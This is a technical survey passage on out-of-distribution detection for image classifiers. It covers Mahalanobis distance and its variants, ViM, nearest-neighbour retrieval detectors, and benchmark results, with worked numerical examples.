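The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in comparisons between classes. What remains is linear in z, like the logits of an ordinary classifier. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance therefore produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Lee and colleagues infer that a softmax classifier's embeddings might be Gaussian too, but this inference is weak because many other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. The term that cancels is still useful for detection because it measures how far out the embedding lies overall, which softmax probabilities do not reflect.

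With a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the nearest class mean classified test images about as accurately as softmax did. With house numbers as the OOD inputs, the detector's AUROC was 93.9%, against 89.9% for maximum softmax probability and 96.7% for ODIN. The paper's best AUROC, 99.1%, came from also changing the pixels of each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, and taking a weighted sum of scores from several layers. Together, these two additions cut FPR95 from 45.5% to 3.6%. Later researchers have mostly used the final embedding alone, so 93.9% is the figure to compare with theirs.

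### When most directions carry no information

The squared distance is a sum over the eigenvectors of S, the directions along which the embeddings vary independently:

M_c(z) = Σ_i a_i² / λ_i

Here a_i is the displacement from the class mean along direction i, and λ_i is the variance in that direction. Each direction adds about 1 to the sum for an ID embedding, whether or not it helps distinguish inputs. With 640 Gaussian dimensions, the squared distance of an ID input averages 640, with a standard deviation of about 36. A foreign input that lies five standard deviations from the mean in a single direction adds only 25 to its total, which is too small to stand out from the normal variation among ID inputs.

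In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) used CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, and found that OOD images had clearly larger distances in the 120 directions with the highest variance. ID and OOD images looked alike in the remaining directions, which contributed much of the total distance. An earlier remedy, the partial Mahalanobis distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) proposed in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, uses only some of the directions, but the user must choose how many.

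Relative Mahalanobis distance avoids that choice. It fits one more Gaussian to the whole training set without regard to class, with mean μ_0 and covariance S_0, and subtracts the distance under it:

M_0(z) = (z − μ_0)ᵀ S_0⁻¹ (z − μ_0)

score(z) = −min_c [M_c(z) − M_0(z)]

The score is a likelihood ratio between the class Gaussian and the global Gaussian. The global Gaussian replaces the background model that Ren had earlier used on pixels. In a direction where all classes have the same mean, the two Gaussians are practically identical, so their terms cancel.

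For a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the subtraction raised AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 74.9% to 81.0%, slightly above the 80.1% from maximum softmax probability. For a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the effect depended on training. The subtraction raised AUROC from 67.2% to 79.9% when the ViT had only its general pretraining, but lowered it from 94.4% to 93.1% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions, leaving little to subtract.

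Low-variance directions can still be useful, however. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, computed the distance from only the first or only the last directions for several pretrained models. One ViT detected best with mainly the low-variance directions, the ones that had obscured the signal on CIFAR-100. The formula also implies that if a foreign input is unusual in a direction where the classes agree, the subtraction cancels that evidence along with the noise.

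### What the logits leave out

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, starts from the opposite problem, which is that a score computed from the logits ignores part of the embedding. The last layer computes the logits as Wᵀz + b. Any change to z that Wᵀ maps to zero leaves every logit unchanged, so maximum softmax, maximum logit and energy cannot detect it. A score based only on the shape of the embeddings has the reverse fault, since it ignores which class the input resembles. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combine the two kinds of evidence in four steps:

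1. Shift the embeddings to a new origin so that the bias b disappears from the logits.
2. Find the main subspace, spanned by the D directions in which the shifted training embeddings are largest.
3. For a new input, measure the length r(z) of the part of its embedding outside that subspace, called the residual.
4. Multiply r(z) by a constant α and treat the result as the logit of one extra class, "foreign".

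The constant α is the average maximum logit on training images divided by their average residual, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the others. The softmax probability of the extra class measures how foreign the input is. With the sign turned so that higher means more ID-like, an equivalent score is

score(z) = log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)] − α · r(z)

where z₁ to z_K are the logits. The first term is the energy score. If α is 2 and two inputs both have an energy score of 11, but residuals of 4 and 9, their scores are 3 and −7. Energy alone would not separate them. On BiT, a large convolutional network, Wang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 90.9% over four OOD sets, against 86.6% for the best earlier method.

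The choice of α can make ViM miss a foreign input whose embedding lies at the new origin. ViM sets α so that the average α · r(z) on training images equals their average maximum logit, so a confidently classified training image has a score near 0. An embedding exactly at the new origin has zero residual, and its logits are also all zero if it has at least as many dimensions as there are classes. With 1,000 classes, its score is then log 1000, or about 6.9, so ViM rates it as more familiar than most of the training data.

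### Blank images that pass as photographs

Such embeddings are a practical problem, because a failed camera or a covered lens can produce similar ones. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduces 17 sets of simple synthetic images that any ImageNet detector ought to reject, including plain black, white and grey images and several kinds of noise. Each set is a test, which a detector fails if its FPR95 is above 10%.

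On ConvNeXt, a convolutional classifier, Mahalanobis distance and ViM both accepted every black, white and grey image as in-distribution, while maximum softmax probability accepted none. Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 models.

The same three methods did well on natural photographs. The paper also introduced NINCO, a set of 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, individually checked to make sure they contain no ImageNet-1K objects. The best detector on NINCO was Mahalanobis distance with a pretrained ViT, a combination that also passed the tests on black, white and grey images. Mahalanobis distance did much worse with most other models.

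### Why short embeddings look familiar

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared classifiers to find out why Mahalanobis distance works better with some than with others. SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, had an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO with this method. A ViT with 84.5% accuracy had a lower FPR95, 31.3%. They traced the difference to the method's two assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance.

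If embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution, their lengths (norms) should hardly vary, because Gaussian samples in high dimensions lie in a thin shell. For a standard Gaussian in 1,024 dimensions, the size of a SwinV2-B embedding, the standard deviation of the length is about 2% of the average. The actual lengths varied far more, both between and within classes, and their distribution had heavy tails, meaning many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce.

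The covariances differed as well. Müller and Hein compared the variance of each class with the shared variance in random directions and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B and 0.05 for the ViT. For SwinV2-B, this means the variance of a single class typically differed from the shared variance by about half.

As a result, longer embeddings in SwinV2-B had larger distances, whether the image was ID or OOD. To confirm this, Müller and Hein scaled the embeddings of the NINCO images and left the ID embeddings unchanged. The detector rejected every foreign image when the embeddings were doubled in length and accepted every one when they were halved. It also accepted them all at zero length, where every foreign image had the same all-zero embedding.

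A point at the origin looks familiar even though no training image lies there. The mean squared distance of the training embeddings from their own class means always equals the number of dimensions, here 1,024, because each direction contributes an average of 1. The all-zero embedding therefore looks more familiar than a typical training image unless every class mean is more than √1024, or 32, standard deviations away from it. Pixel densities had the same problem at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

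Blank images are affected most because they contain little variation, which tends to produce weak activations and therefore short embeddings. But in many models, the natural foreign photographs in NINCO had longer embeddings on average than ImageNet images, which contradicts an earlier view that foreign inputs have short embeddings. A detector therefore can't solve the problem by rejecting short embeddings.

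### Scaling every embedding to unit length

The repair is to divide each embedding by its own length before doing anything else:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ computes the class means, the shared covariance and the distances using ẑ instead of z. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the method has no hyperparameters.

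Dividing each embedding by its own length can change the ranking of Mahalanobis distances because the operation is not linear. Invertible linear changes of coordinates, such as dividing all embeddings by the same number, leave the distances unchanged because S changes to match. Dividing by length turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so the detector no longer accepts a blank image because its embedding is short. It accepts the image only if the embedding points in a direction where some class's embeddings lie.

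After the change, the variance mismatch in SwinV2-B fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and the embeddings were closer to Gaussian. False rejections also spread more evenly across classes. At the usual threshold, the rejected ID images came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

The table shows FPR95 (%) on NINCO for seven of the classifiers that Müller and Hein tested, all pretrained on larger image collections than ImageNet-1K.

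| Classifier | Maximum softmax | ViM | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 48.2 | 50.4 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| DeiT3-B | 61.0 | 55.3 | 47.4 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 38.7 | 37.2 | 27.7 | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| ViT-B, CLIP pretraining | 49.7 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| ViT-B, augreg2 | 62.1 | 71.0 | 58.5 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| ViT-B, augreg | 56.8 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
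| ViT-L, augreg | 47.0 | 31.7 | 26.5 | 24.2 | 28.9 |

On SwinV2-B, unscaled Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax probability, and scaling cut the share of foreign images it accepts to little more than half. Scaling also helped relative Mahalanobis distance, reducing the share it accepts from 48.2% to 34.4%. Scaled Mahalanobis distance did better than the scaled relative version, so variation in length seems to have been a bigger problem on this model than uninformative directions.

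Scaling embeddings to unit length had a larger effect on the synthetic images. SwinV2 had failed 10 of the 17 tests, a ConvNeXtV2 model had failed 5, and a ViT with CLIP pretraining had failed 14. All three passed every test with unit-length embeddings.

### Why the augreg models gain nothing

Scaling lowered the average FPR95 for 41 of the 44 ImageNet models in the study. Two of the three exceptions, shown in the last rows of the table, are ViTs trained with "augreg", a carefully tuned combination of data augmentation and regularization. One of them is the ViT that outperformed SwinV2-B at detection in the earlier comparison.

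Dividing each embedding by its length corrects nothing in these models, because their embeddings already vary little in length, the length does not correlate with the score, and the distribution is close to Gaussian. The base-size model's variance mismatch is 0.05 with or without this scaling. The scaling also discards any information the length carries about an image, which would explain why FPR95 on NINCO rises by more than four points for both models instead of staying the same.

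The good fit seems to depend on the last stage of training. The augreg2 model starts from the same pretrained network as the augreg ViT-B but was fine-tuned with a different learning rate and different augmentations. It is slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), but the lengths of its embeddings vary widely and its FPR95 with the plain distance is 69.8%. An engineer who fine-tunes a model can therefore lose good detection without seeing accuracy drop. Müller and Hein do not explain why the original recipe produces such regular embeddings.

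Mahalanobis distance can fail even when the Gaussians fit closely, if a foreign class resembles a known one. The best detector in a study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, an augreg ViT with plain Mahalanobis distance, missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals because they look like the ImageNet class "sea lion". It also missed 84% of doughnuts, which the model often classified as bagels. The seal photographs do contain enough information to tell the two animals apart, since a ViT trained as an ImageNet-21K classifier labelled 92% of them as fur seals.

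### Is unit length the right amount of scaling?

Janiak and colleagues treat unit length as one setting of a dial. They replace z with

z / ‖z‖^β

which keeps the direction and changes the length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). Setting β to 0 gives the original method and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++. When they tried values from −2 to 2, the best one varied widely between models and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in length.

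An operator doesn't have the OOD set in advance, so Janiak and colleagues choose β from ID data. For each value of β, they multiply the number of directions in which the data spread locally by the rate at which the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next, then pick a turning point of the resulting curve. Over 12 ImageNet classifiers and five OOD sets, average FPR95 was 37.2% without scaling, 36.0% with scaling to unit length and 35.3% with the chosen β.

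The extra gain of 0.7 points is small for the added work. The method is more useful for preventing the harm that scaling features to unit length can cause. For two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, unit-length scaling raised FPR95 from 35.7% to 38.7% in one and from 25.3% to 28.2% in the other, while the chosen β kept it at 35.8% and 25.3%.

### Using the distances to the other classes

A different criticism is that the detector looks only at the nearest class. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that an ID embedding usually lies close to one mean and far from all the others, while a foreign embedding has more even distances. They therefore add the variance of the distances across classes to the score, using unit-length embeddings:

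score(z) = −min_c M_c(ẑ) + α · Var_c[M_c(ẑ)]

Here α is a weight, unrelated to the α in ViM. Suppose two inputs both have a smallest squared distance of 10. The squared distances to two other classes are 30 and 30 for the first input, and 12 and 12 for the second. The variance is 88.9 for the first and 0.9 for the second, so the first now scores higher.

Their tests also provide a separate check of unit-length scaling. Scaling lowered FPR95 from 62.9% to 47.4%, averaged over three models (ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B) and five OOD sets. Adding the variance term lowered it further, to 44.7%. The variance term alone performed poorly, with an FPR95 of 88.9%.

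The theory behind the variance term relies on neural collapse, a pattern in which long training clusters each class tightly around its mean and spaces all the means equally far apart. A ViT-B embedding has 768 dimensions, too few for a thousand equidistant means, which need at least 999. Consistent with this, the term raised average AUROC by 1.2 points on ResNet-50 and Swin-B but by only 0.3 points on ViT-B.

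Kim and Yoon tuned the weight α on validation images from OpenImage-O, which is also the source of one of the five OOD test sets. Mahalanobis++ needs no foreign images, so the comparison somewhat favours the new method. A variant without α, which uses a ratio, had a slightly lower FPR95 on ResNet-50 (40.0% against 41.3%), which suggests that tuning does not account for the whole gain.

### Rare classes

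Most benchmarks have roughly equal numbers of training images per class, but many real data sets have a few common classes and many rare ones. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026) found in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* that this imbalance affects the length of embeddings. In the models they examined, embeddings of rare classes were about 1.1 to 1.5 times as long as those of common classes, so the plain distance partly measures how often a class occurred in training.

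Rare classes are also a reason the detector needs a shared covariance. A covariance estimated from n examples can describe variation in at most n − 1 directions, so five examples cover at most four directions out of hundreds. Peng and colleagues pool the covariance over all classes, as Lee and colleagues did, and add a small constant to the variance in every direction so that none is zero.

They tested the two choices separately on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, using a classifier with ordinary training and a correction for class frequency. The table gives the average AUROC (%).

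| Embeddings | Separate covariance per class | Shared covariance |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 46.5 | 45.4 |
| Unit length | 77.7 | 85.7 |

Sharing the covariance adds eight points, but only when the embeddings have unit length. Apart from the added constant, combining unit-length embeddings with a shared covariance is almost the same as Mahalanobis++. The combination is not the best choice for every network. For one model with a specialized training method, it reached 70.6%, while the original embeddings with separate covariances reached 72.0%.

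The ordinary classifier's energy score, which needs only the logits, had an AUROC of 85.1% in the same test. The gap was wider on FPR95, which was 46.4% for the repaired distance and 50.5% for energy.

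## How does nearest-neighbour retrieval detect foreign inputs?

Mahalanobis distance works well only when Gaussians describe the embeddings reasonably well. A retrieval detector doesn't need the embeddings to be Gaussian, because it compares a new input directly with the stored training embeddings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) brought this idea from anomaly detection to deep classifiers, after the embeddings of every class had failed a standard test for normality.

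### From stored examples to a decision

The method takes four steps:

1. Pass every ID training example through the encoder, divide each embedding by its length, and store the results as the reference bank.
2. Embed a new input and scale it in the same way, which gives a vector z.
3. Compute the distance from z to every stored embedding and take the k-th smallest, r_k(z). The score is −r_k(z).
4. Reject the input if the score is below the threshold.

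The threshold comes from ID data alone. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) describes computing the distance from each bank entry to its k-th nearest neighbour, then picking a threshold that, say, 99% of these distances fall below. An entry must not count as its own neighbour, because its distance to itself is always zero. Held-out ID data are safer than the bank for setting the threshold, because an encoder may place its training examples closer together than new ones.

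For unit-length vectors, ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. *OODD* (2025) notes that cosine similarity takes less computation.

### Distance as an estimate of density

If k of the n stored embeddings lie within distance r_k(z) of z, the ball of that radius holds a share of about k/n of the ID probability. Dividing by the volume of the ball gives the density:

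p(z) ≈ k / (n · c · r_k(z)^d)

Here d is the dimension of the space the embeddings lie in, and c is the volume of a ball of radius 1. If each embedding has m numbers and is scaled to unit length, the embeddings lie on the surface of a sphere, so d is m − 1.

With m = 2 the surface is a circle, and an angle describes each embedding. Suppose k is 2 and a bank holds a tight class at 10°, 12°, 14°, 16° and 18° and a spread-out class at 90°, 100°, 110°, 120° and 130°. On a circle d is 1 and c is 2, because a stretch extending r to each side of a point has length 2r, so the density is 2/(10 · 2 · r), or 0.1/r. Two points separated by an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart. The input at 24° has its two nearest entries at 18° and 16°, so its distance to the second is 2 sin 4°, or 0.140.

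| Input | Distance to second-nearest entry | Estimated density |
|---|---|---|
| 13°, ID, inside the tight class | 0.017 | 5.7 |
| 24°, foreign, beside the tight class | 0.140 | 0.72 |
| 135°, ID, at the edge of the spread-out class | 0.261 | 0.38 |
| 55°, foreign, between the classes | 0.635 | 0.16 |

Among the examples in the bank, the largest distance to a second-nearest neighbour is 0.347, for those at 90° and 130°. A threshold of 0.347 accepts every stored example and rejects the input at 55°, but it also accepts the foreign input at 24°.

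The density values mean little in a real embedding space. With 2,048 numbers per embedding, the exponent on the distance is 2,047, so a 1% longer distance lowers the density estimate by a factor of about 700 million. A detector only needs to rank inputs by how foreign they are, and distance gives the same ranking as density.

### The Bayes argument and its premise

Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on the k-NN distance gives the same decisions as a Bayes classifier, which accepts an input when the estimated probability that it is ID reaches a chosen level β. If a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD, that probability is

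P(ID | z) = (1 − ε) · p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) · p_in(z) + ε · p_out(z)]

The bank provides an estimate of p_in, but p_out is unknown, so the theorem assumes that OOD inputs never fall in the dense ID region and have a constant density c₀ everywhere else. The probability that an input is ID then reaches β exactly when p_in(z) is at least βεc₀ / [(1 − β)(1 − ε)]. Since the estimate of p_in falls as r_k rises, this condition sets an upper limit on r_k. When ε and β are both ½, the detector accepts an input if the ID density there is at least c₀.

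The result depends on the assumption that foreign inputs are evenly spread. The proof also puts the boundary of the dense region wherever the theorem needs it, but that choice isn't essential, because a constant OOD density over the whole sphere would lead to the same rule. Likewise, a constant density over pixel space made likelihood the best possible score.

Real foreign images are not spread evenly over the sphere. If they were, they would be trivial to reject, because in 512 dimensions, the size of the CIFAR-10 embeddings in the paper, a random point on the sphere has a probability below 10⁻²⁷ of lying within distance 1 of any of 50,000 stored embeddings. Evenly spread inputs would also produce about the same FPR95 on every OOD set, whereas an ImageNet classifier with ordinary training gave 10.9% on Textures and 78.2% on Places, a set of scene photographs. The theorem is a reason to use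 k-NN distance when one knows nothing about the foreign inputs, but it does not predict how well the detector will do on any particular kind.

The error bound on the density estimate is also weak. It contains the term (k/n)^(1/(m−1)), which is 0.997 for ImageNet with k = 1,000, n = 1.28 million and m = 2,048. Even a bank a thousand times larger would hardly lower it. Embeddings probably vary in far fewer than 2,048 directions, so the estimate may be much better in practice than the bound suggests.

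### Results from 2022

For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, FPR95 averaged 29.15% over five OOD sets with k-NN distance and 37.94% with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance was still better on three of the five sets. For example, it accepted 9.2% of house-number images, while k-NN accepted 28.0%. Mahalanobis distance had the worse average because it accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the images in two scene datasets.

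On ImageNet, detection performance depended heavily on how the encoder was trained. Supervised contrastive training pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. The table gives FPR95 (%) for a ResNet-50.

| OOD set | k-NN, ordinary training | k-NN, contrastive training | Mahalanobis, contrastive training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 59.8 | 30.2 | 57.2 |
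| SUN (scenes) | 68.9 | 49.0 | 78.2 |
| Places (scenes) | 78.2 | 59.2 | 81.2 |
| Textures | 10.9 | 15.6 | 36.4 |
| Average | 54.68 | 38.47 | 63.24 |

With ordinary training, k-NN distance did worse on Places than maximum softmax probability, which accepted 74.0% of the images. Scenes often contain objects that resemble ImageNet classes, which may explain why their embeddings lie close to the bank. The encoder also affects which sets are easy. With a ViT, k-NN accepted 7.3% of iNaturalist images but 39.9% of textures.

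The ranking of k-NN and Mahalanobis distance can differ between studies even when the architecture is the same. Using a ViT-B/16, Sun and colleagues found that k-NN outperformed Mahalanobis distance on all four sets. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used the same architecture on five sets and found the opposite order on average, with an FPR95 of 54.5% for k-NN and 39.3% for Mahalanobis distance.

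### Unit length and the choice of k

On the contrastive ImageNet model, scaling embeddings to unit length lowered FPR95 by 61 points. Sun and colleagues explain that ID embeddings are longer, which makes the distances between them large. For example, if an ID embedding and its nearest stored neighbour both have length 10 and are 40° apart, the distance between them is 6.8. A foreign embedding of length 4 might be 75° from a stored one of the same length, but at a distance of only 4.9. After scaling, the distances are 0.68 and 1.22, so the foreign input is farther away. Scaling removes the effect of length even when foreign embeddings are not shorter, as with the NINCO photographs.

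The best k was 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet bank, the best k fell to 10, as the density formula suggests, because it depends on k and n only through k/n. A small k makes the score depend on a few stored examples, which may be unusual. If k is larger than the number of stored examples of a class, the k nearest neighbours of an input from that class must include an example of another class, so the input's k-NN distance is at least its distance to the nearest example of another class. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, not far above the best k of 1,000, and a rare class in another data set could easily have fewer than k examples.

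For program code, by contrast, using more neighbours made detection worse. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) used CodeBERT, a language model for code, to embed functions with security flaws and their repaired versions. AUROC fell from 73.9% with one neighbour to 59.8% with 100. They suggest that code is familiar if it matches even one pattern in the training data.

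The same study calibrated the distances by whitening the embeddings, the rescaling used in Mahalanobis distance. The detector still compared each input with individual examples instead of a mean. Whitening raised the best AUROC from 71.0% to 73.9%. The best embeddings came from the third of CodeBERT's twelve layers, before any fine-tuning. A simplified Mahalanobis distance reached only 54.7%.

### Weighting and clipping the stored examples

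Suppose a classifier knows cats and dogs, and a fox's embedding falls in the narrow gap between them. Its k-NN distance is short because both classes are close, although the classifier's logits may show that neither class fits well. Park and colleagues designed NNGuide for such cases. It multiplies the energy score E of the input by a guidance term:

score(z) = E(z) · (1/k) Σ E(z_i) · cos(z_i, z)

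The sum runs over the k stored examples with the highest product E(z_i) · cos(z_i, z), so examples that the classifier recognises confidently count for more. For instance, a stored example with an energy score of 20 and a cosine of 0.6 contributes 12, while one with an energy score of 5 and a cosine of 0.95 contributes only 4.75.

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, average FPR95 was 42.7% for k-NN, 40.0% for energy and 27.8% for NNGuide. Multiplying the k-NN and energy scores gave 33.5%, and removing the confidence weights from NNGuide raised its FPR95 to 36.2%. NNGuide's gain depends on a good classifier. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, it reached 64.6%, only slightly better than energy alone at 66.3%.

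Other stored examples cause trouble because some of their coordinates are extreme. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that in such coordinates, the stored values lay closer on average to near-OOD images than to ID images. Their repair limits each coordinate j of every stored embedding to the range

μ_j − d_j to μ_j + d_j

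where μ_j is the coordinate's mean over the bank and d_j is a chosen percentile of the deviations from it. The embedding of the new input stays as it is. On iNaturalist, which they treat as near-OOD, clipping lowered the FPR95 of k-NN by 5.65 points. Clipping too much discards useful information, so the percentile needs tuning.

Clipping also lowered NNGuide's average FPR95 from 27.9% to 25.3%. However, confidence weights made detection worse on Textures, where NNGuide accepted 24.7% of the images, or 20.4% with clipping, while plain k-NN accepted 15.6%.

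### What the bank costs, and how to shrink it

Storing 1.28 million ImageNet embeddings, each with 2,048 four-byte numbers, takes about 10.5 GB. A random 1% of them takes 105 MB. With the contrastive model, using this smaller bank raised FPR95 only from 38.47% to 39.18%. Sun and colleagues measured 10.5 milliseconds per image with the full bank and 7.0 with the smaller one. Maximum softmax probability also took 7.0 milliseconds.

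A random sample can miss rare classes entirely. If a class has 50 stored examples, a 1% sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. *Coreset* methods instead choose entries that cover the bank. A common version, farthest-point sampling, repeatedly adds the entry farthest from those already chosen. Unlike random sampling, such methods limit how far any discarded entry can be from the nearest kept one, as *LUMIN* (2026) points out.

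Covering the whole bank leaves few entries in dense regions, where most normal inputs fall. *LIBAD* (2026), a benchmark for defects in battery electrodes, compared farthest-point sampling with a version that gives dense regions more entries. At 5% of the full bank, taking density into account lowered FPR95 from 60.4% to 54.3%. Ordinary farthest-point sampling did no better than 56.6% at any size tested.

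One can also cluster the embeddings and keep only the entry nearest each cluster's centre. *PaAno+* (2026) did this to detect anomalies in time series and found almost no loss with 10% of the bank and stable accuracy even with 1%.

At the extreme, the bank stores one prototype per class, such as the class's mean embedding. For ImageNet, 1,000 such vectors take about 8 MB. *CORE* (2026) stores one vector of this size per class, though its score also uses the classifier's confidence. With only class means in the bank, retrieval becomes a distance method and loses the shape of each class. For example, if the class "telephone" contains rotary telephones and mobiles, its mean may lie between the two groups, where there are no telephones.

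### Legitimate inputs in sparse regions

In the circle example, the ID input at 135° is farther from the bank than the foreign input at 24°, so no single threshold can accept the first and reject the second. Local outlier factor (LOF), a method from 2000, addresses this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means that the input is about as isolated as its neighbours, and a much higher value marks an outlier. If we estimate density by the inverse of the second-nearest distance, the ratio is 1.1 at 135° and 3.0 at 24°, which is the right order. (The full method also smooths very short distances.)

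LOF did much worse than k-NN distance on contrastive CIFAR-10 embeddings, where Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 40.06% for LOF and 11.07% for k-NN. CIFAR-10's classes are all the same size, so there may be little difference in density for LOF to correct. LOF can also miss a foreign input whose nearest neighbours are isolated, because the ratio of their density to its own can be near 1.

A change in appearance can make the detector flag many legitimate inputs as foreign. Rainey and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy added noise, and used noisy images as the bank. When they tested four of these classifiers on the original images without the noise, the detector flagged 48% to 92% of the images as foreign, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ID images. The classifiers still labelled 91% to 99% of the originals correctly. They labelled 69% to 87% of real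 radar images of the same ten kinds of target correctly, but the detector flagged only 16% to 32% of those images.

### Hubs

In high-dimensional data, some points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, even unrelated ones. Other points, called antihubs, are never among another point's nearest neighbours. *GICDM* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2026) measured this in common image embeddings, using each point's five nearest neighbours. For ImageNet with DINOv2, the top 1% of points appeared as neighbours 4.4 times as often as the average point, and 10% never appeared. With the newer DINOv3, the figures were 8.0 times and 20%.

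In high-dimensional Gaussian data, two independent samples are almost at right angles, so ‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A point slightly closer to the centre is therefore closer to nearly every other point, which is how hubs arise. More generally, nearest neighbours tend to lie in the direction of higher density, even when more data are added. Scaling vectors to unit length lowers the average share of antihubs only from 20% to 12%.

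In a study of how to evaluate image generators, Salvy and colleagues simulated two sets of points drawn from regions that do not overlap. In high dimensions, points from the first set appeared closer to the second set than the second set's own points were to one another. A k-NN detector that used the second set as its reference would therefore accept foreign points from the first.

One correction divides the distance between points i and j by √(μ_i μ_j), where μ_i is the average distance from i to its nearest neighbours. Repeating this until all the averages are equal removed almost all antihubs. But applying it directly to a new input would divide by that input's own neighbour distance, which is the evidence a detector relies on. GICDM extends the correction to new points and is meant to preserve their position relative to the real data.

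### Wrong entries and old entries

The search ignores class labels, so mislabelled images in the bank do no direct harm, but training on wrong labels harms the encoder that produces the embeddings. In *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024), 9% wrong labels in CIFAR-10 lowered the detectors' median AUROC by more than 5%. k-NN was one of only five methods that reached 90% on at least one of the data sets with wrong labels. *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) proposes cleaning the embeddings of label noise during training and then running the usual k-NN search on them.

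Foreign examples in the bank, whether added by accident or planted by an attacker, are a more direct problem. With k = 1, one stored photograph of a foreign object is enough to make similar photographs look familiar. With k = 50, the bank would need about 50 of them, unless ID examples also lie nearby. A larger k therefore gives some protection against stray entries, but it also makes legitimate classes with few stored examples look more foreign.

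A bank also goes out of date. If engineers retrain the encoder, they must recompute every stored embedding, because the old and new vectors are not comparable. If the legitimate inputs change, the detector starts rejecting good ones. Ievtushenko and colleagues found that code from 2024 security reports lay farther from their bank than any other group they tested, at an average distance of 0.705, compared with about 0.49 for ID code. But their classifier was more accurate on this later code (57.4%) than on code from unfamiliar projects (51.7%), which lay closer to the bank.

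The detector rejects legitimate inputs that are unlike those in its bank, so adding only the inputs it accepts would leave the gaps unfilled. Someone has to confirm that rejected inputs are legitimate before adding them. Given such confirmed examples, *CADIC* (2025) describes an update for anomaly detection that repeatedly selects the new embedding farthest from everything stored, which fills the largest gaps first. *OODD* instead keeps a separate dictionary of embeddings that looked foreign during use and adjusts later scores by comparing new inputs with it. This needs no retraining, but a legitimate input added to the dictionary by mistake could lower the scores of similar inputs.

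## How do the methods compare on images?

Most of the results so far come from papers in which researchers introduce a detector and choose the classifier, the foreign images and the competing methods themselves. Benchmarks that run many detectors on the same classifiers and images are fairer. In recent ones, Mahalanobis distance on unit-length embeddings usually does best, but changing the classifier can matter more than changing the detector. In an older benchmark that most papers still use, plain Mahalanobis distance was close to last.

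### Results from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Müller and Hein ran 16 detectors on 44 public ImageNet classifiers and five OOD sets. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers and introduced a much harder OOD set. The table gives the average FPR95 (%).

| Detector | 44 classifiers, five OOD sets | 8 classifiers, Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, unit length | 34.9 | 72.1 |
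| Relative Mahalanobis, unit length | 38.9 | 70.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 73.2 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 77.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 78.7 |
| k-NN distance | 48.9 | 82.0 |
| Maximum softmax | 52.7 | 78.4 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 73.3 |
| ASH | 90.7 | 92.2 |

ASH, a method from 2023, sets many of the values in an embedding to zero, rescales the rest and usually computes the energy score from the result.

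Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of images that are mislabelled in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without an ImageNet class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had annotators examine each one using reverse image search and a description from a language model. They found that 962 did show an ImageNet object and 980 were too ambiguous to label. The remaining 655 show something else, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

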